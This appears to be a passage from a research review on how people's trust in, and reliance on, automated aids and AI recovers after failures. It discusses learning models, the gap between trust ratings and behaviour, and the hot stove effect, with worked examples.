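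In the first experiment, the adviser was right about 90 per cent of the first 40 ships for one group and 60 per cent for the other. For the remaining 80 ships, it was right 75 per cent of the time for both groups, and nobody told them about the change. This is close to a single step of the ideal test, because the adviser's accuracy fell to 75 per cent for one group and rose to it for the other, then stayed there for longer than it had spent at the earlier level.

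Across the three experiments, people's judgements moved towards the true reliability but trailed behind it and had not quite reached it by the end. The remaining gap might have closed with more time, or it might be a lasting effect of past experience. It could also come from the answer slider, which was reset to 50 per cent before every judgement. If people tended not to move it far enough, both groups would have ended below 75 per cent for a reason unrelated to their history.

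To find out how people learned, Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to the judgements of 240 participants, one person at a time. The simplest successful one was the delta rule, in which each new outcome moves the estimate a fixed share of the way towards it:

New estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong. A version with two learning rates did better still, and was the best model in seven of the eight experimental conditions. It assumes that people keep a slow estimate and a fast one. They report the slow estimate unless the two are too far apart. A gap that large suggests that something has changed, so they report the fast one.

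In the group that started at 90 per cent, the slow rate averaged 0.03, the fast rate 0.35 and the permitted difference 0.31. Someone with these values, and both estimates at 90 per cent, would report 87 after one error. After a second consecutive error, the fast estimate would be 38 and the slow one 85, so the report would drop to 38. One correct answer would then bring the estimates close enough together for the report to jump back to 85. These swings are sharp but involve no hysteresis, because the same threshold applies in both directions.

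Under this model, the effect of a different beginning fades. If the two groups had started from the same guess, their estimates at a slow rate of 0.03 would be about 21 points apart after the first 40 ships and less than 2 points apart 80 ships later. The effect of a temporary drop in reliability also fades. In the third experiment, the adviser's reliability fell from 90 per cent to as low as 30 for 40 ships, then returned to 90 for the last 80. At the average slow rate for that condition, the estimate would be within about two points of 90 by the end. These experiments therefore show a lag, at least in the typical participant.

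Not everyone seemed to learn. In the first experiment, a model with no learning was the best fit for 21 per cent of those who started with the better adviser and 30 per cent of those who started with the worse one, counting only people whose judgements clearly fitted one model best. Some of these people may just not have been trying.

For another 9 and 19 per cent, the best model was one in which people keep their estimate until the evidence against it is strong. This pattern comes nearest to hysteresis. If the adviser is right 75 per cent of the time, one person might come down to an estimate of 80 per cent and another come up to 70, and both might stay there because neither estimate is wrong enough to notice. But the evidence would keep building up, so with enough ships both should eventually change their estimates.

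The second experiment exposed the same people to both falls and rises in reliability, which the colour tasks had not done. Reliability switched between 95 and 55 per cent every 40 ships, without passing through the levels in between, where hysteresis would show up.

### Inertia in robot operators

Researchers sometimes use "inertia" to describe what happens to trust in a robot after its reliability drops. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (2012), Desai, Medvedev and colleagues had people steer a real robot through a slalom course. Operators could let the robot drive itself or share the driving with it, and a demanding second task gave them a reason to let it drive itself. At set places on the course, the robot became unreliable and turned the wrong way. These unreliable periods came early, in the middle or late, and they affected both trust and how often operators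 switched between the two modes.

In a follow-up experiment, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013), Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues measured trust during the run as well as after it. An early drop in reliability lowered trust, but the questionnaire at the end did not detect this. Trust also showed inertia, meaning that it lagged behind changes in reliability. Showing hysteresis would have required keeping the robot at one level of reliability until trust settled, but each run contained several changes. Both experiments were also small, with 12 participants in one and 16 in the other, according to co-author Holly Yanco's slides, *Designing Robots for Humans*.

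The operators' behaviour doesn't show a clear effect of direction either. *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2012) reports 181 mode changes in the slalom data when the robot was unreliable in the middle of the run, 125 when it was unreliable early and 94 when it was unreliable late. About one in ten changes followed a warning about a wrong turn. When operators took over because of a warning, they were slowest to do so if the robot had become unreliable near the start. That is a difference in timing, and perhaps in how quickly beginners recognise a failing robot.

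A small study from the same research group, *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2012), comes closer to measuring how trust returns after a fall. In it, 12 people drove a robot through mazes marked on the floor, making four runs while the robot showed them which way to go. An experimenter secretly controlled the advice, which was excellent on the first run, poor on the next two and excellent again on the last. Trust fell and then moved back towards its initial level. Several people had given the robot 10 out of 10 after the first run, but nobody did after the last.

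Those missing top marks might be a residual loss of trust, but the evidence is weak. The fall in trust was not statistically significant, and the good advice returned for only one run, so trust may still have been rising. Even a proven loss would not establish hysteresis, because everyone started with a good robot and no one reached the same reliability after starting with a worse one.

### A model built on the magnet

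Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues (2024), in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, base a general model of trust in autonomous systems on Ewing's loop. Each time the system acts, the user compares the result with what they expected. Results that meet expectations move trust up one curve, and disappointing results move it down another, steeper one. Trust can settle at either end of the loop, at a level that fits what the system can do or at outright distrust. Once a person's first experiences have moved their trust from its starting point, it never returns there.

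The paper proposes the model but presents no data. The model also combines ideas that need separate tests. A steeper curve on the way down means that trust falls faster than it rises, which is not hysteresis. The loop's horizontal axis shows accumulated experience of met and unmet expectations, but a test of hysteresis would need to plot trust against the system's current reliability. Two people using the same machine today could be at different points on the model's axis because one has used it for longer.

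Its most distinctive claim is that inertia grows with time, so the longer someone has trusted or distrusted a system, the more evidence it should take to change their mind. A user who had distrusted an aid for a year would then need a longer run of successes than one who had distrusted it for a week, even if both started from the same low rating.

Strickland and colleagues' comparison of models gives some reason to doubt this. One of their models weighted all past experience equally, so each new outcome counted for less as experience accumulated. Of the people who could be clearly matched to one model, at most 9 per cent in any condition fitted this one best. Most people reacted strongly to what the adviser had just done, however much they had seen before. But they had seen at most 160 classifications in a single session, and no experiment has tested whether people who have distrusted a machine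 for months respond as readily when it improves.

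## When what people say and what they do recover differently

After a failure, people's trust ratings and their use of the system can recover at different speeds, and sometimes only one of them recovers. The driver whose lane-keeping system swerved may switch it on again the next morning because she has a long commute, but still rate her trust in it 3 out of 7. Or her rating may return to normal within a week while she keeps steering by hand because she has found she doesn't mind it. Her rating and her use of the system may also both recover while she still checks the lane markings far more often than she used to.

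In Ebinger and colleagues' simulator, drivers' behaviour seems to have recovered before their trust did. They went back to their videos when the swerves ended, while their trust was still rising. Manzey and colleagues' spacecraft operators kept checking their diagnostic aid at a high rate even as their trust in it rose, perhaps because the experimenters had told them always to check it.

Cases in which trust returned first are harder to find. The closest is *Under pressure*, the ransomware experiment. In it, 37 people each took three 12-minute trips in a simulator and searched for words on a paper grid while the car drove itself. On one trip, the turn signals failed to come on when the car overtook. On another, the car's screen showed a message with the driver's name and a demand for £200 in Bitcoin. The car otherwise drove normally, and drivers could take over at any time, though nobody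 asked them to.

Trust ratings after these two trips did not differ reliably from each other or from those after a trip with no failure. But in the minute after the event, 32 people went back to their word search when the signals had failed, and only 24 did so after the ransom demand. The doubt people had shown in their behaviour did not appear in their ratings at the end. Their behaviour may also have returned to normal by then, but the researchers recorded it for only 60 seconds.

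Ratings and actions agreed better when the researchers compared individual drivers. Six drivers took back control after the signals failed and nine after the ransom demand, and they reported less trust than drivers who did not. Low trust may have led them to take over, but they gave these ratings after the trip, so taking over may also have lowered their trust. One of the drivers who took over crashed about four seconds after the ransom demand appeared.

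### Do people who trust a system more also use it more?

People who trust an automated system more use it only slightly more, on average. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they used an automated system or followed its advice. (Patton calls this behaviour dependence, another name for reliance in the broad sense.) A correlation of 1 would mean that trust and use matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The average was about 0.15, so trust accounted for roughly 2 per cent of the variation in use.

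The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and both extremes came from the pasteurisation plants. The lowest came from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, where the 18 operators tended to use the controllers slightly less the more they trusted them. The highest came from only six people in Muir and Moray's study. Samples that small can easily produce a high or low correlation by chance.

Trust was more closely related to how much people watched the automation. People who trusted it more watched it less, with an average correlation of −0.31, though this average comes from only three correlations in two studies. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, found a similar correlation of −0.29 between trusting the AI and using the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

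Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, again found a low correlation between the two across people. They also reviewed experiments that varied the automation's reliability, and found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. If the same holds when a machine starts working again after a failure, ratings should recover more than behaviour.

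A person's trust and use can recover together even if the correlation between trust and use across people is low. Suppose one driver rates her trust in her car 4 out of 7 and uses its automation on 90 per cent of trips, while another rates his trust 6 and uses the automation on 50 per cent. After a failure, both ratings drop by 2 points and both drivers' use drops by 20 percentage points. A month later, ratings and use have returned to their original levels. The driver with less trust used the automation more throughout, yet each driver's trust and use fell and rose together. All the correlations in Patton's average compare different people, so they can't show whether each person's ratings and behaviour recover together.

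Pooling people from different groups can also mislead. *Show me the evidence* reports a correlation of 0.43 between trust and agreement with the AI for all participants together. But within groups, divided by the kind of explanation people had received, the correlation was between −0.17 and −0.35. The positive correlation must therefore have come from differences between the groups.

The strongest evidence for a close link between what people say and what they do comes from *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which found correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and how often people switched to an AI's advice. The researchers grouped all the interactions by trust level and averaged within each group, which removes most of the variation between individuals. On average, people seem to accept more advice when their trust is high.

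A trust rating is a poor guide to what one person will do. Among the dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, trust explained 5.8 per cent of the variation in reliance on AI advice. Experience may weaken the link further. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, novices who trusted the aid more were more likely to act on its alarms, but the researchers found no such relationship among certified screeners.

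### Reliance changes while trust stays flat

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli tracked both trust and reliance in the same people. They presented the blue-and-orange colour task as a survey of soil samples. Over six blocks of trials, the aid again either improved from chance to perfect accuracy or declined by the same steps. They recruited 139 people online and analysed 80 of them, 40 in each group, after excluding those whose own accuracy was too close to chance.

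Participants gave their own answer first, then saw the aid's answer and could change their mind. Nobody told them which answers were right. The researchers measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer. Participants also rated 31 times how much they agreed with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system", once before using the aid and again after every ten trials.

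Rated trust stayed flat in both groups and did not differ between them. Reliance rose by about 2 percentage points per block as the aid improved and fell by about 3 as it got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.15 and p = 0.05), but the difference between them was clear. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reliance can change while rated trust doesn't, but weak evidence that people came to rely more on an improving aid, which is the change that matters for recovery.

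People without feedback could hardly see how good the aid was, so it is puzzling that their reliance on it changed at all. It may have changed without any change in their opinion of the aid. For example, someone who is right about 70 per cent of the images on her own will be wrong in 30 per cent of her disagreements with an aid that only guesses, and in all of her disagreements with a perfect aid. If she feels a little less sure about the images she gets wrong, she might switch to the aid's answer half the time when she is wrong and 40 per cent of the time when she is right. Her overall rate of switching would then rise from 43 per cent with the guessing aid to 50 per cent with the perfect one.

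That is close to the roughly 10 points in the experiment, yet her opinion of the aid would not have changed. Holland, Perry and Neyedli suspect that participants couldn't judge their own accuracy, which counts against this explanation, but even a slight feeling of uncertainty would be enough. People can therefore rely on a system more without having regained confidence in it.

People's final accuracy also followed the aid's reliability, but this is even weaker evidence about recovery. Someone who switched to the aid's answer in 40 per cent of disagreements throughout would go from 62 to 82 per cent correct just because the aid's advice had improved.

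Trust ratings predicted behaviour no better among professional pilots. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators do four tasks at once in a simulation. The aviators could hand any task to automation, or accept a prompt to do so that appeared when their performance slipped. In each of four five-minute runs, the automation was either 70 or 90 per cent reliable.

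Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust automation nor their trust ratings after each run predicted how long they left it on. They also used it about as much when it was 70 per cent reliable as when it was 90 per cent reliable. The kind of task mattered more. Out of 68 runs, aviators chose to automate resource management in 59 and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. With only 17 aviators, the researchers could easily have missed a modest relationship between trust and use.

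The aviators performed better when they used the automation more, but they did not report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation even when it worked well. This would be another case of people using a system while continuing to check it, but the researchers inferred the checking from the workload ratings and left the eye movements they had recorded out of the analysis.

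### Why ratings and behaviour diverge

Busy people may rely on a system they don't trust because they have no good alternative. In the aviation study, aviators were more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a higher workload. Pearson (2016) found that 126 people choosing routes for a simulated military convoy trusted an automated aid less as their workload increased. If both results hold more generally, a heavy workload could raise reliance while lowering trust. But the three experiments on workload in Patton's review had conflicting results, so this is far from certain.

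People can also lack an alternative for reasons other than workload. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) thought AI was bad at mathematics but used it anyway. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". They trusted human experts more but were reluctant to ask them. After a failure, a student in this position might go straight back to the AI without trusting it any more than before.

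*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* includes an experiment without feedback in which people whose assistant had been wrong in four conversations reported more errors than people whose assistant had been right. Yet on the next question, each kind of assistant persuaded about nine people in ten. The researchers had chosen the question each participant felt least sure about, so participants had little else to go on, but their lack of confidence explains only part of the result.

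In a later experiment, the last question was instead one that each participant had answered correctly and with great confidence. The assistants persuaded far fewer people, but those with a bad record still persuaded no fewer than those with a good one. Having their own answer made people harder to persuade but did not make them act on the assistant's record.

Changes in self-confidence could explain why use sometimes stays low after trust has returned. In Patton's experiments, as in Lee and Moray's 1994 study, people used automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence.

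Suppose an operator rates her trust at 80 and her self-confidence at 70, and therefore uses the automation. After a failure, she works by hand for a month and her self-confidence rises to 85. Even if her trust returns to 80, she is now more confident in herself than in the automation and may stay with manual control. Rising self-confidence does not explain the colour task, where people's self-confidence stayed at about 80 out of 100.

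Habit is a plausible explanation but less well tested. Patton cites research in which people tended to choose one level of automation and stick with it. In another experiment, people who had trained for seven hours changed levels more often than beginners, perhaps because switching took them less effort. So people may stick with a level because changing it takes effort, rather than out of habit. Either reason could keep use from dropping after a failure, even though trust drops, or keep use low after a person has gone back to manual control. Researchers could test this by switching the system off between sessions, so that everyone has to choose again.

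Ratings may also diverge from behaviour because they cover a different period. Mishler, for example, asked drivers to judge the car over all their drives, but a driver deciding whether to look away from the road needs to know only what the car will do next. People may also judge a system partly by how they have treated it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* raises the possibility that participants who had often followed an assistant's advice concluded from this that it was fairly good.

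Sometimes the measure of behaviour is too coarse to detect doubt. The clearest example is the ransomware experiment, in which the number of drivers who took back control did not differ reliably between the two failures, but the number who returned to their word search did. A driver whose confidence in the car falls from 95 to 75 per cent may still let it drive and just watch the road more.

Coarse measurement can't explain every divergence, though. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people bid for the use of an AI tool, which is a finer measure than switching something on or off. They used the tool less when they saw it make more errors. Whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference to use, but there was some evidence that it changed how well people expected the tool to perform. Participants may have noticed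 how hard the failed tasks were without thinking it important enough to act on.

Ratings can also be too coarse. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, people learned whether the AI had been right and rated, from 0 to 100, how correct they expected it to be in future. In 67.3 per cent of trials, they gave the same number as before. Some may not have changed their minds. Others may have changed them too little to bother moving the slider, rounded to a familiar number or grown tired of the question.

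People were more likely to change their rating when the outcome was further from what they had expected, which could distort a recovery curve. Someone who gives the AI an 80 per cent chance of being right is off by 80 points when it fails but only 20 when it succeeds, so she is more likely to report a change after the failure. Even allowing for this difference, people were slightly less likely to change their rating after a success than after a failure. If confidence returns in small steps, ratings may not show it for some time, and behaviour may seem to recover first.

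### Asking about trust can change reliance

Most of the recovery curves in this field come from repeatedly asking people how much they trust the automation. In a US Naval Postgraduate School dissertation, *The Effect of Intermediate Trust Ratings on Automation Reliance*, Torner (2023) tested whether these repeated ratings affect what people do. Torner had 118 people identify drones in images with help from an automated aid, and varied how often they rated their trust.

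Giving ratings along the way made people rely on the aid more and report higher trust in retrospect, but it did not change how quickly they responded. Torner concludes that such ratings might help people calibrate their reliance, but are unsuitable for research meant to measure trust without influencing reliance.

Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, found a related effect at the same institution. They showed 192 people 21 images that an AI had supposedly labelled. Some participants had to agree or disagree with the AI's advice, while others only acknowledged it. Those who had to agree or disagree said afterwards that they were more willing to leave such decisions to the AI in future, although its advice was right only 48 per cent of the time. This makes Torner's finding more plausible but does not replicate it,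 because participants judged individual pieces of advice rather than rating their trust, and the researchers measured only what people said they would do.

If asking about trust also affects people who have just seen a failure, some of the rise in trust that Lee and Moray, and Ebinger and colleagues, recorded after failures may have come from their repeated questions and not have been unaided. Trust might recover more slowly or less fully at home or at work, where nobody asks people to rate the machines they use. Researchers do not yet know how large this effect is, or whether asking speeds up recovery as well as raising trust and reliance in general.

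A comparison group solves part of the problem. Mishler's drivers all completed the same questionnaires, including those whose car never failed, so if the questions raised everyone's trust equally, the difference between the groups would still show the effect of the failure. The comparison would fail if the questions had a stronger effect on people who had reason to doubt the car. Ebinger and colleagues had no such group for the whole drive, so they could not separate the effect of the questions from the effect of good driving.

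In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people could rate a robot whenever they chose instead of at fixed intervals. This avoids interrupting them and makes it easier to connect a change in trust with the event that caused it. However, when someone gives no rating for five minutes, researchers can't tell whether trust stayed the same or the person was busy. Deciding to give a rating may also influence later behaviour, just as answering a prompt can.

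### What researchers need to measure

To show that trust has recovered, researchers need ratings from before the failure and enough ratings afterwards to see the curve level off. The rating question should specify whether it concerns the system's whole record or its next use. To show that reliance has also recovered, they need to record the same people's behaviour at the same points, in a task that people could reasonably do without the system. They should also measure checking, for example by tracking how often people look at the road or open the original data. Measuring workload and self-confidence would help explain any difference between the recovery of trust and reliance, since both can change how much people use a system even if they trust it as much as before.

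Counting how often people accept advice is not enough, because accepting bad advice is no improvement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Suppose an aid is right 80 per cent of the time. Before a failure, a user accepts 90 per cent of its good advice and 60 per cent of its bad advice. Some weeks later, she again accepts 90 per cent of the good advice but only 20 per cent of the bad. She is now using the aid better than she did before it failed, even though her overall acceptance has dropped from 84 to 76 per cent, which looks like incomplete recovery.

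Researchers should wait until the end of the study to ask a randomly chosen group of participants for trust ratings, and compare that group's behaviour with everyone else's. Otherwise they can't tell how much of the recovery came from the system's good performance and how much from being asked for ratings during the study.

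## How disuse stops trust from recovering: the hot stove effect

When people stop using a machine because it failed, they usually also stop finding out how well it works, so they may keep distrusting it even if the failure was bad luck or the maker has since fixed the fault. Lee and See suggested this may be why trust recovered only partly in the pasteurisation plant.

The idea applies to much more than automation. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They showed that ordinary learning from experience can lead people and organisations to avoid risk and resist change, as they often do. This behaviour had usually been explained by character or culture.

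### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. People choose the options they think will work well.
2. A bad outcome lowers their estimate of the option they chose.
3. With a lower estimate, they choose that option less often or give it up.
4. They learn about an option mainly by choosing it.

People therefore correct underestimates less often than overestimates. Suppose two neighbours buy cars with the same parking assistant. One neighbour's assistant works perfectly at first, and he comes to think it never fails. He keeps using it, sees it clip a kerb now and then, and lowers his opinion to about the right level. The other neighbour's assistant clips a kerb on the first day. She parks by hand from then on, so she never sees it park well and her opinion stays low. Their average opinion of the assistant is now too low.

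*The Hot Stove Effect* (Denrell and Le Mens, 2023) describes the same asymmetry in people's choice of restaurants, and reviews studies in which it can explain mistrust. Neither neighbour has to reason badly for this to happen. Without exaggerating the failure or disliking machines, the woman can draw a fair conclusion from the little she has seen, then stop using the machine and so get no new evidence about it.

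Denrell and March concluded that learning of this kind is biased against risky options and new ones. An option with variable results can easily look bad by chance, and people have little earlier experience with a new option to offset a poor start. A newly installed automated aid often has both disadvantages.

### An aid that is right nine times out of ten

Suppose a bookkeeper sorts 80 per cent of invoices correctly on her own. She receives an automated aid that sorts 90 per cent correctly, though she doesn't know its accuracy. She starts as if she had already seen it give 11 answers, 9 of them right, so she estimates its reliability at 82 per cent. After each use she adds the new result to the count. She uses the aid as long as her estimate is at least 80 per cent, because below that she expects to do better alone.

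If the aid fails on the first use, her estimate drops to 9 out of 12, or 75 per cent. If it first fails on the second use, her estimate is 10 out of 13 (77 per cent), and if on the third, 11 out of 14 (79 per cent). In all three cases she stops using the aid, and she never resumes because she sees no more answers that could raise her estimate. If the first three answers are right and the fourth is wrong, her estimate is exactly 80 per cent, and she carries on.

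The chance that the aid gets at least one of its first three answers wrong is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. More than a quarter of such users therefore give up on it within three uses, even though it makes half as many mistakes as they do. Others give up later, after several failures close together, and in the long run about 38 per cent stop using it. The rest eventually learn that the aid is right 90 per cent of the time. The average estimate across everyone who tried it ends up at about 85 per cent, even though every user counted its mistakes correctly.

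The error does not cancel out across good and bad aids. If the aid were right only 70 per cent of the time, users who overrated it would keep using it until they learned how often it was wrong, and all of them would eventually stop.

Now suppose that the aid keeps running after she stops, and that she can see whether its answers are right. If she stopped after a failure on the first use, three correct answers bring her estimate to 12 out of 15, or 80 per cent, and she resumes using it. The next three answers will all be correct 73 per cent of the time. Otherwise she needs to see more answers, but with an aid this reliable she will eventually start using it again.

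The table shows how her estimate changes if the aid fails on the first use and then makes no more mistakes. In the middle column, she looks at one answer in four until her estimate returns to 80 per cent, and then at all of them.

| Invoices since the failure | Sees every answer | Sees one in four at first | Sees none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 81% | 77% | 75% |
| 12 | 88% | 80% | 75% |
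| 20 | 91% | 87% | 75% |

More experience at the start would have protected her. If her initial 82 per cent had come from 110 past answers instead of 11, she would have left only after three failures in a row.

The example gives a failure the same weight as a success, but Yang and colleagues found that people adjust their trust more after a failure. If each failure counted as two, a failure in any of the first seven uses would make a user stop, and 52 per cent of users would stop within those seven uses. A user who stopped after a failure on the first use would have to see seven correct answers before returning. Overreacting to failures makes the hot stove effect much worse, though the effect occurs without it.

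### Cutting back instead of stopping

Many people who lose trust in a system use it less but don't stop using it. Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that using a system less is enough to produce the bias.

In Denrell's illustration, someone tries an option twice. Its results vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If the first two results average more than zero, the person tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. The person then takes the simple average of all the results. Across many such people, the mean of these averages is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of people have an average below zero.

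The bias arises because later results dilute early good luck more than early bad luck. Someone whose first two results average +1 collects ten more, each worth zero on average, so their overall average will typically be 2/12, or 0.17. Someone whose first two average −1 collects only one more, so their overall average will typically be −2/3, or −0.67.

For this kind of rule, with the dividing line at the true average, the average error is:

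Bias = −σ√k × (h − l) / (√(2π) × (k + l) × (k + h))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the results, k is the number of first trials, h is the number of further trials after a good start and l is the number after a bad one. The bias is larger when results vary more, and disappears when h and l are equal. A few extra trials after a bad start reduce the bias. With two first trials and ten more after a good start, it is −0.235 if people stop after a bad start, −0.141 if they try once more and −0.034 if they try five more times.

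Denrell proved that the average will be too low for any distribution of results, not just for these numbers, as long as a better first impression always leads to more trials. The result also holds for people who give extra weight to their latest experience. The delta rule assumes this kind of weighting, and it described many people's judgements well when Strickland and colleagues compared learning models.

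As long as people keep trying an option, even rarely, the bias fades as they gain experience with it. Someone who still uses the aid for a few invoices a week will therefore slowly regain trust in it, while someone who never opens it will not regain any.

Recovery may also depend on which tasks people keep using the automation for. In three experiments, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (*Adapting to the algorithm*, 2022) told people how accurate an algorithm was and gave them summaries of their own performance. People relied on the algorithm when the task was harder and ignored it when the task was easier. This is sensible, but if hard cases are also harder for the algorithm, people who use it this way will see it fail more often than its overall record suggests.

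### Stopping can be sensible

Leaving a doubtful aid alone may still be the best policy, because trying it risks extra errors. When the bookkeeper's estimate of the aid's accuracy has dropped to 75 per cent, she expects to get one fewer invoice right for every twenty on which she tries it. If she has only a few invoices left, she should stop using it.

With thousands of invoices ahead, she should be more patient than her simple rule allows. If the aid turned out to be right 90 per cent of the time, it would give her, on average, one more correct answer in every ten later invoices, which would soon make up for any correct answers she lost in a few trials. But even a patient user should give up after enough early failures, and some of the aids abandoned will be good ones.

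In *Rational Learning and Information Sampling*, Le Mens and Denrell (2011) proved that systematic errors can arise even among people who decide rationally when to try an option, process the results perfectly and know how their sample came about. Earlier explanations of such biases had mostly assumed that people do not realise how selective their own experience is. The proof applies when the search is "interested", meaning that people care about the outcome of each trial as well as what they learn from it. The bookkeeper's search is interested because today's invoices have to be right, whereas an engineer testing the aid could feed it a thousand old invoices just to count its errors.

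So the objection may be correct about what each person should do, but the resulting beliefs are still biased across people. Denrell's later paper shows this bias in Bayesian learners, who combine new evidence with what they already know exactly as probability theory requires. Each learner faces an option whose true value is equally likely to be above or below zero. They try it twice, then ten more times if they believe its value is positive and once more if they believe it is negative.

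The learners' beliefs are correct when averaged over all learners and options. All the learners know that only half the options are really below zero, yet 53.4 per cent of them end up with a negative belief when single results are moderately noisy, and 57.7 per cent do when the variance of the noise is five times as large. The average is still correct because negative beliefs are based on few trials and tend to be mild, while positive beliefs are based on more trials and can be stronger.

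A firm that asked its staff about a range of new AI tools might therefore find that most were slightly unimpressed, even if the tools were as good as the staff had expected. The majority view would be misleading even if every answer were a reasonable summary of one person's experience.

Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias against new and risky options. But people who learn this way also stay longer with bad options. A bookkeeper who waited for 50 results before judging any aid would rarely abandon a good one, but she would also use every poor one 50 times.

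### What people can see after they stop

The hot stove effect assumes that people learn about a system mainly by using it. This is its weakest premise when applied to automation, because some systems keep running whether or not anyone relies on them. A driver who has stopped believing her collision warning still hears it, and can look up to see whether there was any danger. But if she switches off lane-keeping, she never sees how it would have steered. The effect should therefore be stronger for systems that take over a task than for systems that only give information about it.

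Seeing an assistant's answers can restore trust only if people can tell whether those answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI. Some were told the correct answer after every conversation, so they could keep learning about an assistant even when they ignored its advice. With this feedback, assistants with a good record persuaded people 67 per cent of the time, and assistants with a bad record 21 per cent. Without it, a good record gave assistants no advantage.

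In some jobs, people find out whether the machine was right only if they take a particular action. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), de Véricourt and Gurkan model a person supervising a machine that repeatedly makes high-stakes recommendations, such as whether to perform a biopsy. If the doctor overrules a recommendation to biopsy, there is no tissue sample to show who was right.

De Véricourt and Gurkan show that such a supervisor may hesitate for ever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely, even though their only aim is to make the best decision each time. According to ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), an announcement from the business school where both work, people who regularly overrule a machine need not be averse to algorithms. In the model, the supervisor also sometimes comes to believe wrongly that the machine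 is better, so missing feedback doesn't always lead to distrust. The hot stove effect predicts distrust because a low opinion of the machine is what cuts off the feedback.

Employers can make sure workers keep seeing how an automated system performs by making its use compulsory. In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, a 2005 paper on how people form opinions of each other, Denrell argued that a bad first impression of someone is more likely to change in people who see that person often. Similarly, a nurse who must use the hospital's automated drug cabinet on every shift will see it work whether she trusts it or not. However, Denrell, Karaman and colleagues write in *Information Sampling, Judgment, and the Environment* that making people try an avoided option again improves their opinion of it only under certain conditions.

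For automation, one such condition is presumably that people still pay attention. Rittenberg and colleagues, at Dalhousie University's Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, reported that trust kept falling while an aid improved from useless to perfect. The lab offers inattention as a possible explanation: users may have quickly learned that the aid's answers were not worth considering, then become less and less likely to check them. The answers remained on the screen throughout, so this would be a hot stove effect without any visible disuse. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the lack of feedback alone might explain the result.

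People who have stopped using an aid can still learn about it from others, but those others may have stopped too. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a "Collective Hot Stove Effect", in which a group's opinion develops an asymmetry like the one in individual opinions. If people avoid products with bad reviews, and only buyers write reviews, a product with an unlucky start attracts few of the customers who could correct its rating, while one with a lucky start attracts plenty and its rating soon falls to the right level. A colleague who has kept using the aid is therefore a better source than an average rating, though she may have kept using it because she was lucky.

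Updates can also bring people back to an aid they have stopped using. In *The Evaluative Advantage of Novel Alternatives*, Le Mens and colleagues use a model to explain why people often prefer new products to similar older ones. Some people had a bad experience with the older product and never used it again, so their opinion was never corrected, whereas nobody has had a bad experience with the new one yet. People might likewise be willing to try a new version of an aid, even if it works no better than the old one.

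People benefit from this only if they know about the update and regard the new version as a different product. Someone who has already stopped using the software has no reason to return if the maker improves it without telling anyone. Announcing the improvement is a form of help, like the message about a new model in Pareek and colleagues' experiment. Only what people learn from using the new version counts as unaided recovery.

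Lower trust may not always lead to less use, either. The correlations between trust and use that Patton collected were weak on average, and people who have no good alternative may go straight back to a system they distrust. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that even serious AI errors did not much change how people used AI if they felt it let them do more. One participant's chatbot repeatedly said that a task was almost finished, then failed ten hours before a meeting. An American medical student said their trust couldn't be broken because they had never had any.

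People like these should escape the hot stove effect, because they keep seeing what the system does. But the finding concerns people who felt they had gained from AI, and they had the most reason to keep using it. It suggests that trust should recover best where people depend on the system for reasons that have little to do with trust, and worst where they can easily do without it.

### Few tests with automated aids

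No published experiment appears to have tested the whole argument with an automated aid. Such an experiment would let one group stop using the aid after a failure, make a second group continue, and show a third group the aid's answers after they stopped. It would then ask everyone what they thought of the aid. If the hot stove effect holds, people who stopped using the aid and no longer saw its answers would have the lowest opinion of it.

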